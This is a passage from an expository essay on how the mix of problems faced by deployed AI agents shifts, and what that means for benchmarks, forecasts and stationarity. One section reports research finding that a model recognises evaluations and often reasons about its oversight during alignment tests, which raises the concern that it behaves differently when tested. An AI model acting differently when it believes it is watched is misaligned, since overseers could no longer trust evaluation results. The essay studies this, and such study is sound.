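- C_m is the cost when the designer chooses after seeing m problems, each an independent draw from the actual distribution.
- C_known is the cost when the designer knows the actual distribution and chooses the best solver for it.

Suppose a scheduling service will work for either a hospital or an airline. One solver takes 1 second on hospital problems and 10 on airline problems, another does the reverse, and a third takes 4 seconds on both. If the designer doesn't know the customer, the third solver is the safest choice, so C_0 is 4 seconds. A designer who knows the customer can pick the right specialist, so C_known is 1 second. A single sample problem reveals the customer, so C_1 is also 1 second.

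In general, the costs satisfy

C_known ≤ C_m ≤ min(C_0, C_known + ε_m)

C_m can't be lower than C_known because no amount of sampling helps a designer beat the best solver for the actual distribution. It can't be higher than C_0 because the designer can always ignore the sample. To stay within C_known + ε_m, the designer times every program on the sample and picks the one with the lowest average. Some programs will look faster on the sample than they really are, but the expected loss from this is at most

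ε_m = B√((ℓ + 1) ln 2 / (2m))

where B is the longest time any program takes on a problem and ℓ is the maximum length of a program in bits. This term shrinks to zero as m grows. As in Tadepalli and Natarajan's framework, the designer never has to estimate the distribution.

The guarantee is too weak to be very useful in practice. If programs have at most 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) and B is 10 seconds, getting ε_m down to 1 second takes about 35,000 sample problems. With 64 samples, ε_m is 23 seconds, which is longer than any program can take.

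The gap between C_0 and C_known can also disappear. Suppose the scheduling service might get any blend of hospital and airline problems. On an even blend, each specialist averages 5.5 seconds, so the third solver is the best choice even for a designer who knows the blend. Since C_known refers to the least favourable distribution, it rises to 4 seconds, the same as C_0. By the minimax theorem, the two are equal whenever the family includes every blend of its members and the designer may choose among programs at random. Knowing the blend can still help a lot. If 90% of problems come from the hospital, the hospital specialist averages 1.9 seconds. How much a designer gains depends on how lopsided the actual blend is, which the three costs don't capture.

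Learning also has its own cost, F(m), which the designer pays once. Spread over Q later problems, it pays off if

F(m)/Q + ε_m < C_0 − C_known

In the original example, an hour spent on learning saves 3 seconds on each later problem, so it takes 1,200 problems to recover the hour. If the customer changes before then, some or all of the hour is lost.

### Solvers written for one distribution

Koganti and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.2 to write the solvers. The model proposes a structure that the sample problems might share, writes a program to measure it, and uses the measurements to write a solver. The system ranks candidate solvers on 32 validation problems, first by solution quality and last by speed, and the model revises promising ones over several rounds. The finished solver is ordinary code that doesn't call a language model.

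They tested the method on 21 artificial distributions, three for each of seven kinds of optimisation problem, with 64 training problems and 500 test problems per distribution. In one distribution, a salesperson has to visit cities that lie along two nearly parallel lines. The best tours go out along one line and back along the other, so the solver sorts the cities along the lines. It found the optimal tour every time, in about 0.2 milliseconds.

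On a scale where 1 is optimal, the solvers averaged 0.971. They were typically 345 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, and 17 times faster than exact solvers with a time limit. Some gave up a lot of quality for this speed. The solvers for two of the three graph-colouring distributions scored about 0.80, which corresponds to roughly 25% more colours than necessary. An exact solver found the minimum every time in about a tenth of a second. The theory doesn't cover this trade-off, since it only compares correct programs.

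The training problems probably explain only part of the speed. When Koganti and colleagues ran the same system without them on 12 of the distributions, it produced solvers of almost the same quality. Training problems made the solvers faster on nine of the 12, by up to 36 times, but the geometric mean speedup was only about 2.3 times. Much of the advantage over standard software may therefore come from the language model's existing ability to write solvers.

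Koganti and colleagues also used problems from PACE, a programming competition. One task is to find a small set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one of them. Their solver gave valid answers for all 100 test networks in 2.9 seconds on average, while the competition programs ran for 75 to 125 times as long and found sets about 3% smaller. That ratio somewhat overstates the solver's speed advantage, because the competition programs keep improving their answers until time runs out. When Koganti and colleagues stopped three of these programs early, none matched the solver's quality after 10 seconds, but all three beat it after 30. Results were similar on a second PACE task. On a third, drawing networks with few crossing lines, the solver was over 34,000 times faster than the best fully valid competition program, and its drawings had 3.4% more crossings.

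In all these tests, the later problems came from the same distribution as the samples, or in PACE's case a similar one. Koganti and colleagues acknowledge that specialised solvers may get worse when the distribution changes, and they leave robustness as "important future work". They did run one related test, in which they renumbered the points in each network. This doesn't change the problem mathematically, but average quality across nine distributions fell from 0.945 to 0.867. Almost all of the loss came from two solvers, one of which must have dropped from a perfect score to a little over 0.5. Those two evidently relied on the numbering, which can easily happen when every sample shares the same numbering pattern.

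Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a distribution must last to make up for the time spent writing a solver for it. For each distribution, writing the solver took about 3.5 hours of recorded processing time, 22 calls to the language model and 767,000 tokens (pieces of text). At typical speeds, the solver then saves about 4.4 seconds per problem compared with Gurobi, so it makes up for the 3.5 hours after roughly 2,900 problems. Compared with the exact solvers, it saves only 0.2 seconds per problem and needs about 62,000 problems. These estimates leave out the model's fees and any loss of quality. A busy service might reach either number in a day, but a small one might need the distribution to stay the same for years.

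### Success as a weighted average

For most deployed agents, success matters more than running time. If class i has share p_i of the problems and the agent succeeds on a fraction s_i of them, then

overall success = Σ p_i × s_i

Suppose the mix changes from p to q while the success rate in each class stays the same. Overall success then changes by Σ (q_i − p_i) × s_i. If d is the total variation distance between the two mixes, half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, the change is limited by

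|change in success| ≤ d × (best class's success rate − worst class's success rate)

This follows because the shares in each mix add up to 1, so the classes that grow gain a total share of d and the classes that shrink lose the same amount. The growing classes add at most d × s_best to overall success, and the shrinking ones take away at least d × s_worst. The rise is therefore at most d × (s_best − s_worst). Swapping the two mixes gives the same limit for a fall. The fall reaches this limit when all of the lost share comes from the best class and goes to the worst.

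Take a specialised agent that succeeds on 95% of coding tasks and 60% of research tasks, and a general agent that succeeds on 85% of both. With 80% coding and 20% research, the specialised agent is ahead:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, against 85%

If the mix changes to 40% coding and 60% research, it falls well behind:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, against 85%

The mixes are 0.4 apart and the specialised agent's success rates differ by 35 points between classes, so the bound allows its overall success rate to fall by at most 14 points, and here it falls by the full 14. The general agent's overall rate doesn't change, because it succeeds equally often in every class. The two agents tie when 60 + 35c = 85, where c is the coding share, which gives c ≈ 71%. A developer choosing between them only needs to be confident about whether the coding share will be above or below 71%.

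Overall success is linear in the shares, so temporary changes average out for an agent that stays the same. If half of a year's requests arrive at 80/20 and half at 40/60, in either order, the average coding share is 60%, and the specialised agent succeeds on 81% of the year's requests. The general agent would have succeeded on 85%, so choosing the specialised agent based on the 80/20 period alone would still have been a mistake.

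The bound applies to errors in estimating the problem mix from a log as well as to real changes in the mix. The earlier log of 1,000 problems in 20 classes had an expected error of at most 0.07. With a 35-point spread in success rates, the expected error in the forecast of overall success is therefore at most about 2.5 points. The earlier drift of 0.3 in a month could lower the specialised agent's overall success rate by up to 10.5 points.

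### Benchmark averages and expected use

A benchmark's mix of problems often reflects which tasks were easy to collect and grade. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in the US labour market. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most of the work in both fields is digital. Employment is only a rough guide to what people ask agents to do, and programmers use them heavily. But a law firm would learn very little from an average score across these benchmarks.

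It would be better to publish success rates for each class, so that readers can weight them by their own shares. A firm that expects the mix q can then calculate Σ q_i × s_i instead of using the published average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing scores weighted in this way for a few standard settings, alongside the usual average. For MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, this requires a score for each subject and data on how much users ask about each one. The paper also recommends reporting the worst-scoring subjects separately, because a weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness in a rare class.

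Reweighting can't help with classes that the benchmark leaves out, and it is unreliable for classes with few tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, legal tasks make up 0.3% of the mapped examples, or about 58 tasks across all 43 benchmarks. With 58 independent tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Most of that error would carry over to the reweighted score for a firm that does mainly legal work, no matter how many programming tasks the benchmarks contain.

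Problems can also be classed by difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) compares the distribution of difficulty in a benchmark with the distribution in its intended use. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of tasks that would have to move by how far they would have to move. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, moving a tenth of the tasks from 0.4 to 0.5 counts as 0.01, while moving them from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 0.08. Total variation distance would be 0.1 in both cases if each difficulty level were its own class. The Wasserstein distance makes more sense here because an agent's success rate probably doesn't change much between neighbouring levels of difficulty. The paper uses this distance to prove a limit on how far a benchmark can distort scores and change rankings.

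### When the problems inside a class change

Both class-by-class reporting and reweighting assume that an agent does as well on a class in deployment as it did in the test. If the rates change from s to s′ while the mix changes from p to q, the full change in success is

Σ (q_i − p_i) × s_i + Σ q_i × (s′_i − s_i)

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix, which reweighting corrects. The second is the effect of changes within each class, and neither the old test scores nor a perfect count of the new mix contains any information about it.

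Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in coding in *RealSWE*. They found that 88% of real requests to coding agents describe only the bug or the feature, sometimes with a little context. Only 7% of tasks in the standard benchmarks SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are this sparse, because those tasks come from detailed reports on public software projects. So they rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match real requests. They kept the code and the correct fix the same, which let them compare success on the same tasks with the original and rewritten descriptions.

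All seven models tested did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. The ranking also changed, with one model moving from fourth place to second. Missing information hurt performance, especially when the task didn't state what the program should have done, which lowered bug-fix scores by about 8 points. Casual wording by itself had no significant effect. The models could not ask follow-up questions, and the tests left out the strongest models of the time, so the loss in practice may well be smaller.

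These results let us compare the two sums for a real case. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the seven models, solved 59.4% of the original bug fixes and 48.3% of the original feature requests. Among tasks of these two kinds, feature requests make up 58% of SWE-Bench Pro but only 42% of the JetBrains messages that Slinko and colleagues classified. Reweighting from the first mix to the second raises the model's expected success from 52.9% to 54.7%. Keeping the second mix but using the model's success rates on the rewritten tasks lowers it to 46.4%. In this example, the change in success rates within classes has more than four times the effect of the change in mix, and in the opposite direction, so reweighting alone would have made the forecast worse.

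Even the corrected figure covers less than half of the JetBrains messages. The other 55% are questions, plans, reviews and other requests, and these tests don't measure how often the agent succeeds at them. Its overall success rate would be 21% if it failed at all of them and 76% if it succeeded at all of them.

Dividing problems into finer classes can help with some changes within a class. If a benchmark separates bug reports that state the desired behaviour from those that don't, a shift between the two becomes a change of mix, and reweighting works again. But the analyst has to notice the difference first, and splitting classes leaves fewer test tasks in each. Finer classes also don't help if the right answer to the same request changes, for example because a new law has come into force.

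### Test problems and real conversations

Tests can differ enough from real use for a model to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 respond to real ChatGPT conversations and to traditional tests, including mathematics questions, coding tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read each record and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

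The total variation distance between the test records and the real ones must be more than 0.93, because the probability of the label "evaluation" alone differs by that much.

A distance this large doesn't prove that success rates differ. The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py, which may have little to do with difficulty. A more serious concern is that a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. In the alignment tests, which measure whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. If such reasoning changes its behaviour, the success rate measured for a class is wrong for deployment even when the tasks are identical, and reweighting the classes won't correct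 it.

Other evidence suggests that recognition is less reliable in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%. Which model had written the responses explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use records, so part of the signal didn't come from the problems. The OpenAI comparison avoids this because GPT-5.2 wrote all the responses. Li and colleagues also had to use public records, which probably don't match any company's traffic.

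Benchmarks of harmful requests differ from ordinary use partly by design. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares prompts from two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The paper notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

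Replaying past conversations avoids much of the problem because the sample keeps the users' own mix of problems and their wording. Williams and colleagues found that the detector labelled replayed conversations as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. They also looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Among the kinds they could compare, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused failures in the past.

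Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it had no clear advantage over assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, which was a good guess for many of the 20 categories. Replay also reproduces only the traffic in the log, and Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons can all change what users send.

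## How a problem distribution can change

### Five kinds of change

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' messages. At first, 20% of the messages ask for refunds, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. Five kinds of change can then affect how well the agent does:

- The mix changes. After the shop sells a bad batch of kettles, refund requests rise to 40% of messages. Each one reads like the earlier ones and needs the same reply.
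- A new class appears. The shop starts to sell subscriptions, and customers ask how to cancel them.
- The inputs inside a class change. The shop opens a phone line, so many refund requests now reach the agent as error-filled transcripts of speech. The right replies stay the same.
- The right answer to the same input changes. The shop cuts its return period to 14 days, so a customer who wants to return a kettle after three weeks should no longer get a refund.
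- The measure of success changes. The shop used to count a conversation as a success if the customer stopped writing. Now it also requires that the customer doesn't come back with the same problem within a week.

One event can cause several of these changes at once. For example, launching subscriptions creates a new class of problems, shrinks the shares of the old classes, and may come with new refund rules.

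A new measure of success differs from the other changes because the problems stay the same. An agent's score could fall from 90% to 75% even if the messages and its replies were identical. Researchers in reinforcement learning still treat this as a change in the environment. They usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a rule that gives rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a standard assumption that neither rule changes over time. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) restates a more general definition, in which any component may change and the "scope of non-stationarity" is the set of components that do.

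### Label shift, covariate shift and concept drift

Machine learning has standard names for some of these changes. The names come from classification, where a program receives an input x and predicts a label y. For the shop's agent, x is the customer's message, and y can be the class of the request or the right reply. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, defines each type of change by what changes and what stays fixed.

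In label shift, the distribution of labels, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. The bad kettles cause label shift if y is the class of the request, since there are more refund requests but they read the same as before. The textbook's example is medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. The phone transcripts are an example if y is the right reply. The coding tasks that Kim and colleagues rewrote in the sparse style of real requests are another, because the correct fix for each task didn't change.

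In concept drift, which the textbook calls concept shift, P(y | x) changes, as when the shop shortens its return period. P(x) can change too, although it stays fixed in the purest cases. Some writers use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of inputs and labels.

A change can be both label shift and covariate shift. If the wording of a message always settles its class, then P(y | x) is 0 or 1 and remains so whatever happens to the mix. But many messages are ambiguous. Suppose "it isn't working" makes up 10% of messages about faulty goods, 10% of messages about logging in, and none of the rest. While each of these two classes has a 20% share, such a message is equally likely to belong to either. If login problems rise to 60% of all messages and faulty goods stay at 20%, the chance that it concerns logging in becomes

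(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 75%

Nothing has changed within either class, but the agent's best guess about what the same words mean is now different. A change in the mix of classes can therefore lower success rates within a class if the agent keeps interpreting ambiguous messages as it did before.

A new class fits label shift less well, because there are no earlier inputs with its label, and this can make corrected counts wrong. For the earlier classifier, which catches 80% of a class and wrongly adds 5% of everything else, the corrected share is (measured share − 0.05)/0.75. Dive into Deep Learning gives the version for many classes, which solves a set of linear equations, and warns that it works only if the new data contain no unseen classes. Suppose questions about cancelling subscriptions now make up 10% of messages and the classifier mistakes 60% of them for refund requests.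 The true refund share is still 20%, but the measured share rises from 20% to 25.5%, and the corrected share is 27%.

Concept drift can be invisible in a log of messages, because customers may send exactly the same requests after the return period changes. In the textbook's extreme example, all "cats" become "dogs" and vice versa while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. The shop's agent would need other information, such as the new policy or complaints about its replies.

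### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any of the five changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A new return policy takes effect at midnight, customers might take years to move from typing to speaking, and refund requests rise after every Christmas. Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on how often it is measured, since a shift that takes a week looks sudden in monthly totals and gradual in hourly ones.

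The pattern of change determines which old records are useful. After a sudden change, even yesterday's records can be misleading. When change is gradual, the most recent records are the best guide, and the window methods were designed for this case. When change recurs, much older records may be better. If refund requests make up 40% of messages every January and 15% the rest of the year, then on 1 January an estimate based on December's messages will be far too low, while one based on last January's will be right. Dive into Deep Learning describes the opposite mistake, in which a recommendation system goes on suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas.

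An agent can also prepare for recurring change. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of questions about ice cream, which come back every summer, so an agent with limited memory could learn when to keep that knowledge. The agent needs to see several cycles first. The shop may have 50,000 messages from last January, but they all come from a single January, which may have been unusual.

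### Weekly cycles

Suppose the shop gets the same number of messages every day, and refund requests make up 40% of them on Mondays and 10% on all other days. The mix changes from day to day, so the assumption of a fixed distribution is false as stated. But the mix is predictable once the agent knows the day. Each day of the week has a fixed mix, which the agent can estimate by counting the messages of each type that arrive on that day.

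Counting all the days together gives a refund share of (40 + 6 × 10)/7 = 14.3%, which is not the correct share for any day. Splitting the log by day avoids this error but leaves fewer messages for each estimate. If the pattern varied by the hour, the agent would need a separate mix for each of the 168 hours in a week. With 10,000 messages a week, that's about 60 messages per mix. After one week, a share of around 14% would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.35 points for the combined count.

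Whether a stream is stationary depends partly on the information used to assign the probabilities. An analyst who receives the log without dates, and doesn't know which day it begins, should give every message a 14.3% chance of being a refund request before reading the log. For the analyst, any given sequence of messages is also equally likely to start at any point in the log. The stream is therefore stationary for the analyst but non-stationary for the shop's staff, who know the date.

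### Hidden regimes

Now suppose the shop's website can be either working or faulty. Login problems make up 10% of messages when it's working and 60% when it's faulty. The two conditions are equally likely at the start, and after each message there's a 1 in 1,000 chance that the website switches from one to the other. The agent can't see which condition the website is in.

Every message then has a 35% chance of being about a login problem, and the probability of any sequence of messages doesn't depend on the date, so the stream is stationary. But the share of login problems in the last 200 messages will usually be close to 10% or 60%, so it will almost always be a misleading estimate of the constant 35% probability.

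The recent count is still useful for the near future, because there's a 91% chance that the website will be in its current condition 100 messages from now. After 5,000 messages, the odds are almost exactly even, so the recent count is a poor forecast. Because the stream is ergodic, a very long log gives a share of 35%, though that isn't the share in either condition. The recent count is therefore more useful for staffing the shop's help desk this afternoon, and the long log is more useful for staffing it next year.

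Researchers disagree about whether to call such a stream stationary, mostly because they use the word differently. As *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) explains, the word has the same meaning in the study of time series as it does here. In reinforcement learning, it means that the environment is fixed, so any given way of acting always performs equally well. An agent that handles login problems badly does worse while the website is faulty, so someone who treats each hour as a separate environment would call the stream non-stationary. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent chooses between two coins, each with a fixed chance of being swapped for one with a different bias. They call it non-stationary, even though the rule for swapping never changes.

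### Is non-stationarity only ignorance?

The faulty website seems to change the stream only because the agent can't see the website's condition. Someone might argue that all non-stationarity is like this:

1. Every change in the problem distribution has causes.
2. We can add these causes to our description of the state of the world.
3. Once the state includes all the causes, a fixed law gives the probabilities of the next state.
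4. So the world is stationary, and it looks otherwise only to people who don't know its full state.

Researchers agree on much of this. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* notes that any source of non-stationarity can be included in an unobserved state, which makes the resulting model stationary in the reinforcement-learning sense. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly treats a process as non-stationary because the factors that drive its changes are unobserved. Kumar and colleagues go further and call non-stationarity "a subjective matter", since every environment is stationary relative to complete information about the universe.

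The premise that every change has causes doesn't require determinism. If some events are pure chance, the argument still works as long as their probabilities follow a fixed law. It would fail only if the basic laws changed for no reason, which seems unlikely to matter for a shop.

The premise that we can add the causes to the state is always true mathematically, because we can add the date. The rule "on 3 March the mix is this, and on 4 March it's that" never changes, however much the mix does. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* uses the time index in this way, as a stand-in for unobserved factors. But adding the date works for every possible stream, even one whose mix someone picks afresh each morning, so we learn nothing about a particular stream from it. The argument is informative only if the added causes are things like product faults and holidays.

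Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow in the sense that matters for counting, because a stream can follow a fixed law of change without being stationary. Suppose that every year, 10% of the customers who still phone the shop switch to chat for good. The law stays the same, but the number of phone customers falls from 100 to 90, then 81, and so on. A stream is stationary only if the law also leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged from one step to the next. This is impossible when the state includes the date, because the date only moves forward.

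If the laws are deterministic and the state includes everything, the next message is certain, so the argument also leaves no problem mix that could be constant. Kumar and colleagues observe the same about their agent with complete information, which predicts every outcome perfectly. We usually say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though the thrower's hand movements determine the result, because we can't measure those movements. A problem mix likewise describes the situation of someone who doesn't know the full state, and for that person it can change.

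The most practical objection is that an agent needs many occasions with the same state to estimate a probability by counting, and the full state may never recur. Suppose the shop's mix depends on only 30 yes-or-no causes, such as whether it's a Monday and whether there's a sale. That gives about a billion combinations. Even if all were equally common, an agent that gets a million messages a day would need about three years to average one message per combination, and a relative frequency based on one message is always 0% or 100%.

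Kumar and colleagues use a published estimate that the state of the whole universe contains at most 10^120 bits of information. An agent that remembers everything relevant would eventually make good predictions, because its average loss per observation from not knowing the state is at most the information in the state divided by the number of observations. But this limit only becomes meaningful after roughly 10^120 observations, and an agent could not store that much information anyway. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, and so can't hold an accurate and detailed model of it.

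The argument is still useful as advice to add causes that come up often and that the agent can observe. If the shop connects its agent to the website's status page, the agent can see the previously hidden regimes and count the messages in each one separately. The day of the week is just as easy to add. A new consumer-protection law is harder because such a change may happen only once. Calling one-off changes "only ignorance" doesn't help anyone forecast them.

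### How a fixed world can look changing

An agent that can observe everything it needs may still lack the memory or computing power to use it. Kumar and colleagues argue that a stationary environment can then appear non-stationary to the agent, which can never stop adapting.

In one example from Kumar and colleagues, each bit in a stream differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. An agent with plenty of memory learns which it is, and from then on it predicts the next bit correctly 90% or 80% of the time, or 85% on average. Kumar and colleagues compare this with an agent that can store only one bit. This agent stores the latest observation, so its memory keeps changing even though p is fixed. It relies on the average value of p, 0.45, so it always predicts that the bit will stay the same. It's right 90% of the time if p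 is 0.1 but only 20% if p is 0.8, an average of 55%. Cleverer rules could narrow this gap, but a good prediction requires both the latest observation and the value of p, and one bit can't hold both.

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, measured the effect in a simulation called the Half-Moon World. It has twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. At each step, the agent either moves at random to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its current region. Its task is to predict the probability that it would see black. Its whole memory is a single number w, which it converts into the prediction y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Each time it looks, it adjusts w by

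w ← w + α(s − y)

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size α controls how strongly it reacts. A fixed w can do no better than a constant prediction of 50%, which has an average loss of 0.69. (The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it saw.) Agents that kept adjusting w did much better. With the best step sizes tested, the loss was 0.10 for an agent that looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 at 50%, and 0.45 at 20%. These losses correspond to giving the correct colour a typical probability of 90%, 79% and 64%. Very large step sizes did worse than the constant prediction, because the agent became overconfident and adapted too slowly after it crossed into the other region.

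*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) shows that tracking can beat converging to a single answer even when the rules of the world are fixed. But the single answer was a weak competitor, because it ignored everything the agent had seen recently. In the paper's colour-prediction experiment, a fixed rule that remembered the last colour and predicted the same again would also have beaten it, without any further learning. So the experiment supports memory of recent events at least as much as it supports continual learning.

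Another test of the idea used Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned the average value of simple patterns of stones over many games and then stopped learning. A second program started each game with no learned values and learned the patterns' values for the current position by simulating how play might continue. The second program won most of their games and spent less time learning overall. Learning during the game helped even though the rules of Go never changed, because the program couldn't represent every position, and a stone in the centre that is good on average can lose a particular game.

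### The big world hypothesis

These toy agents have tiny memories, but Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton suggested in 2024 that the effect will often persist in larger agents. According to their big world hypothesis, the agent in many decision problems is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their main argument for expecting this to last. More computing power makes agents larger, but it also makes the world more complex, and sharper sensors produce data that are harder to simulate.

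The thesis contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that's right, a sufficiently well-trained agent might cope with new situations without further learning.

The big world view has some theoretical support. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, analysed decision makers with a limited number of memory states. In very small worlds, they did almost as well in the long run as an ideal reasoner, but the gap widened as the world became more complex. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that researchers often impose such limits by hand. They instead model the agent as part of the environment, so it's always smaller than the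 environment, and describe a setting in which any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. However, unlike the shop's agent, the agent in this setting has the goal of continuing to behave in new ways that it can learn to predict, which more or less guarantees that stopping is a mistake.

The hypothesis is vague about how many problems are "many", but the shop can still test whether its agent is in a big world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that a simulated big world should show no diminishing returns to capacity, so that making the agent much larger always improves its predictions substantially. If the shop tried ever larger agents on the same messages and the improvement soon levelled off, that would be evidence that capacity wasn't the problem. The remaining errors might come from chance or from causes that no agent could observe, such as a return policy that nobody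 had told it about. The shop could also compare two identical agents, one of which stops learning. If the frozen agent still did as well as the other after a year, the shop would have little reason to think its agent needed to keep adapting.

Limited capacity also explains some kinds of apparent change much better than others. An agent may well be too small to remember everything relevant about each customer and product, but a mix of 20 classes takes only 19 numbers to store, since the shares add up to 1. If a large and accurately sorted log shows refund requests rising from 20% to 40%, the agent's size does not explain the increase.

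## How steady problem frequencies are in deployed systems

Measuring how steady a problem mix is in practice requires usage records, and most of these belong to the companies that run the systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes summaries of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index. The company samples conversations and has Claude match each to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. In November 2025, the most common task on the chat service Claude.ai was "modifying software to correct errors", which made up 6% of conversations.

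### Successive samples of Claude traffic

In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) compared its November 2025 sample with earlier ones. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) added a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026. Together they give this series, in which the API is the interface that developers' programs use to call the model:

| Sample | Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Ten commonest tasks, API | Computing and mathematics, Claude.ai |
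|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | 40% |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | – |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 34% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | 35% |

The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 24% of conversations in November and 19% in February. The ten may not be the same tasks in both samples, but no ten tasks made up more than 19% in February, so November's top ten must have lost at least five percentage points. The total variation distance between the two task mixes is therefore at least 0.05. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the February sample had a million conversations and, if they were independent, a share of 19% would have a standard error of only 0.04 percentage points.

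Computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, kept about the same total share, near 35%, over those three months. A broad class can stay steady while the shares of narrower tasks within it change. There is some doubt about the coding figures, though, because Anthropic also reports that this share of Claude.ai traffic has fallen by 18% since August 2025. An 18% fall to 35% implies a starting share of about 43%, which is higher than the 40% peak in the earlier report. The two reports may have calculated the share differently, so it is safer to say that coding was near 35% in November and February than that it stayed there all year.

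Anthropic also sorts conversations by purpose. From November to February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If work accounts for the rest, it stayed at 46%, and the distance between the two mixes is 0.07. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter break in some countries. A fall in coursework raises the other shares even if nobody uses Claude more for those purposes, but that alone would have raised personal use only to 38%. One possible explanation for the other four points is the large number of new users who signed up from around February. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

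### Chat and programmatic traffic

The mix of tasks on the API is quite different from the mix in chat. In November 2025, computing and mathematics made up 46% of API traffic and 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative work, such as handling email and processing documents, made up 13% of API traffic, three percentage points more than in August. Between August and February, the ten most common API tasks grew from 28% to 33% of the total, while chat became less concentrated.

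Some of this drift comes from people moving between products. Programmers have been shifting their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic goes through the API. This changes the mix of problems each product receives, even if people want the same things from Claude overall. A company that runs only one of the products still faces drift, because its agent receives different problems.

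The move also changes what counts as one problem. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are for coding, and each of those becomes ten calls while every other request remains one call. Coding then makes up 500 of 550 calls, or 91%, although it is still half of the requests. The mix of tasks in a log of calls can therefore change a lot when only the software has changed.

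The shares of narrow classes changed much more in relative terms. Two kinds of API work, automated trading and sales outreach (which includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to them), at least doubled their shares between November and February. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, but this is weak evidence that new classes have become rare. O*NET describes existing occupations, so a new kind of request will usually be classified under the nearest existing heading.

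### Hours, weekends and deadlines

The earlier samples each covered about a week. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic switched to sampling a small part of its traffic continuously, which reveals daily and hourly patterns. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The distance between the weekday and weekend mixes is therefore almost 0.15, about twice the change in purposes from November to February.

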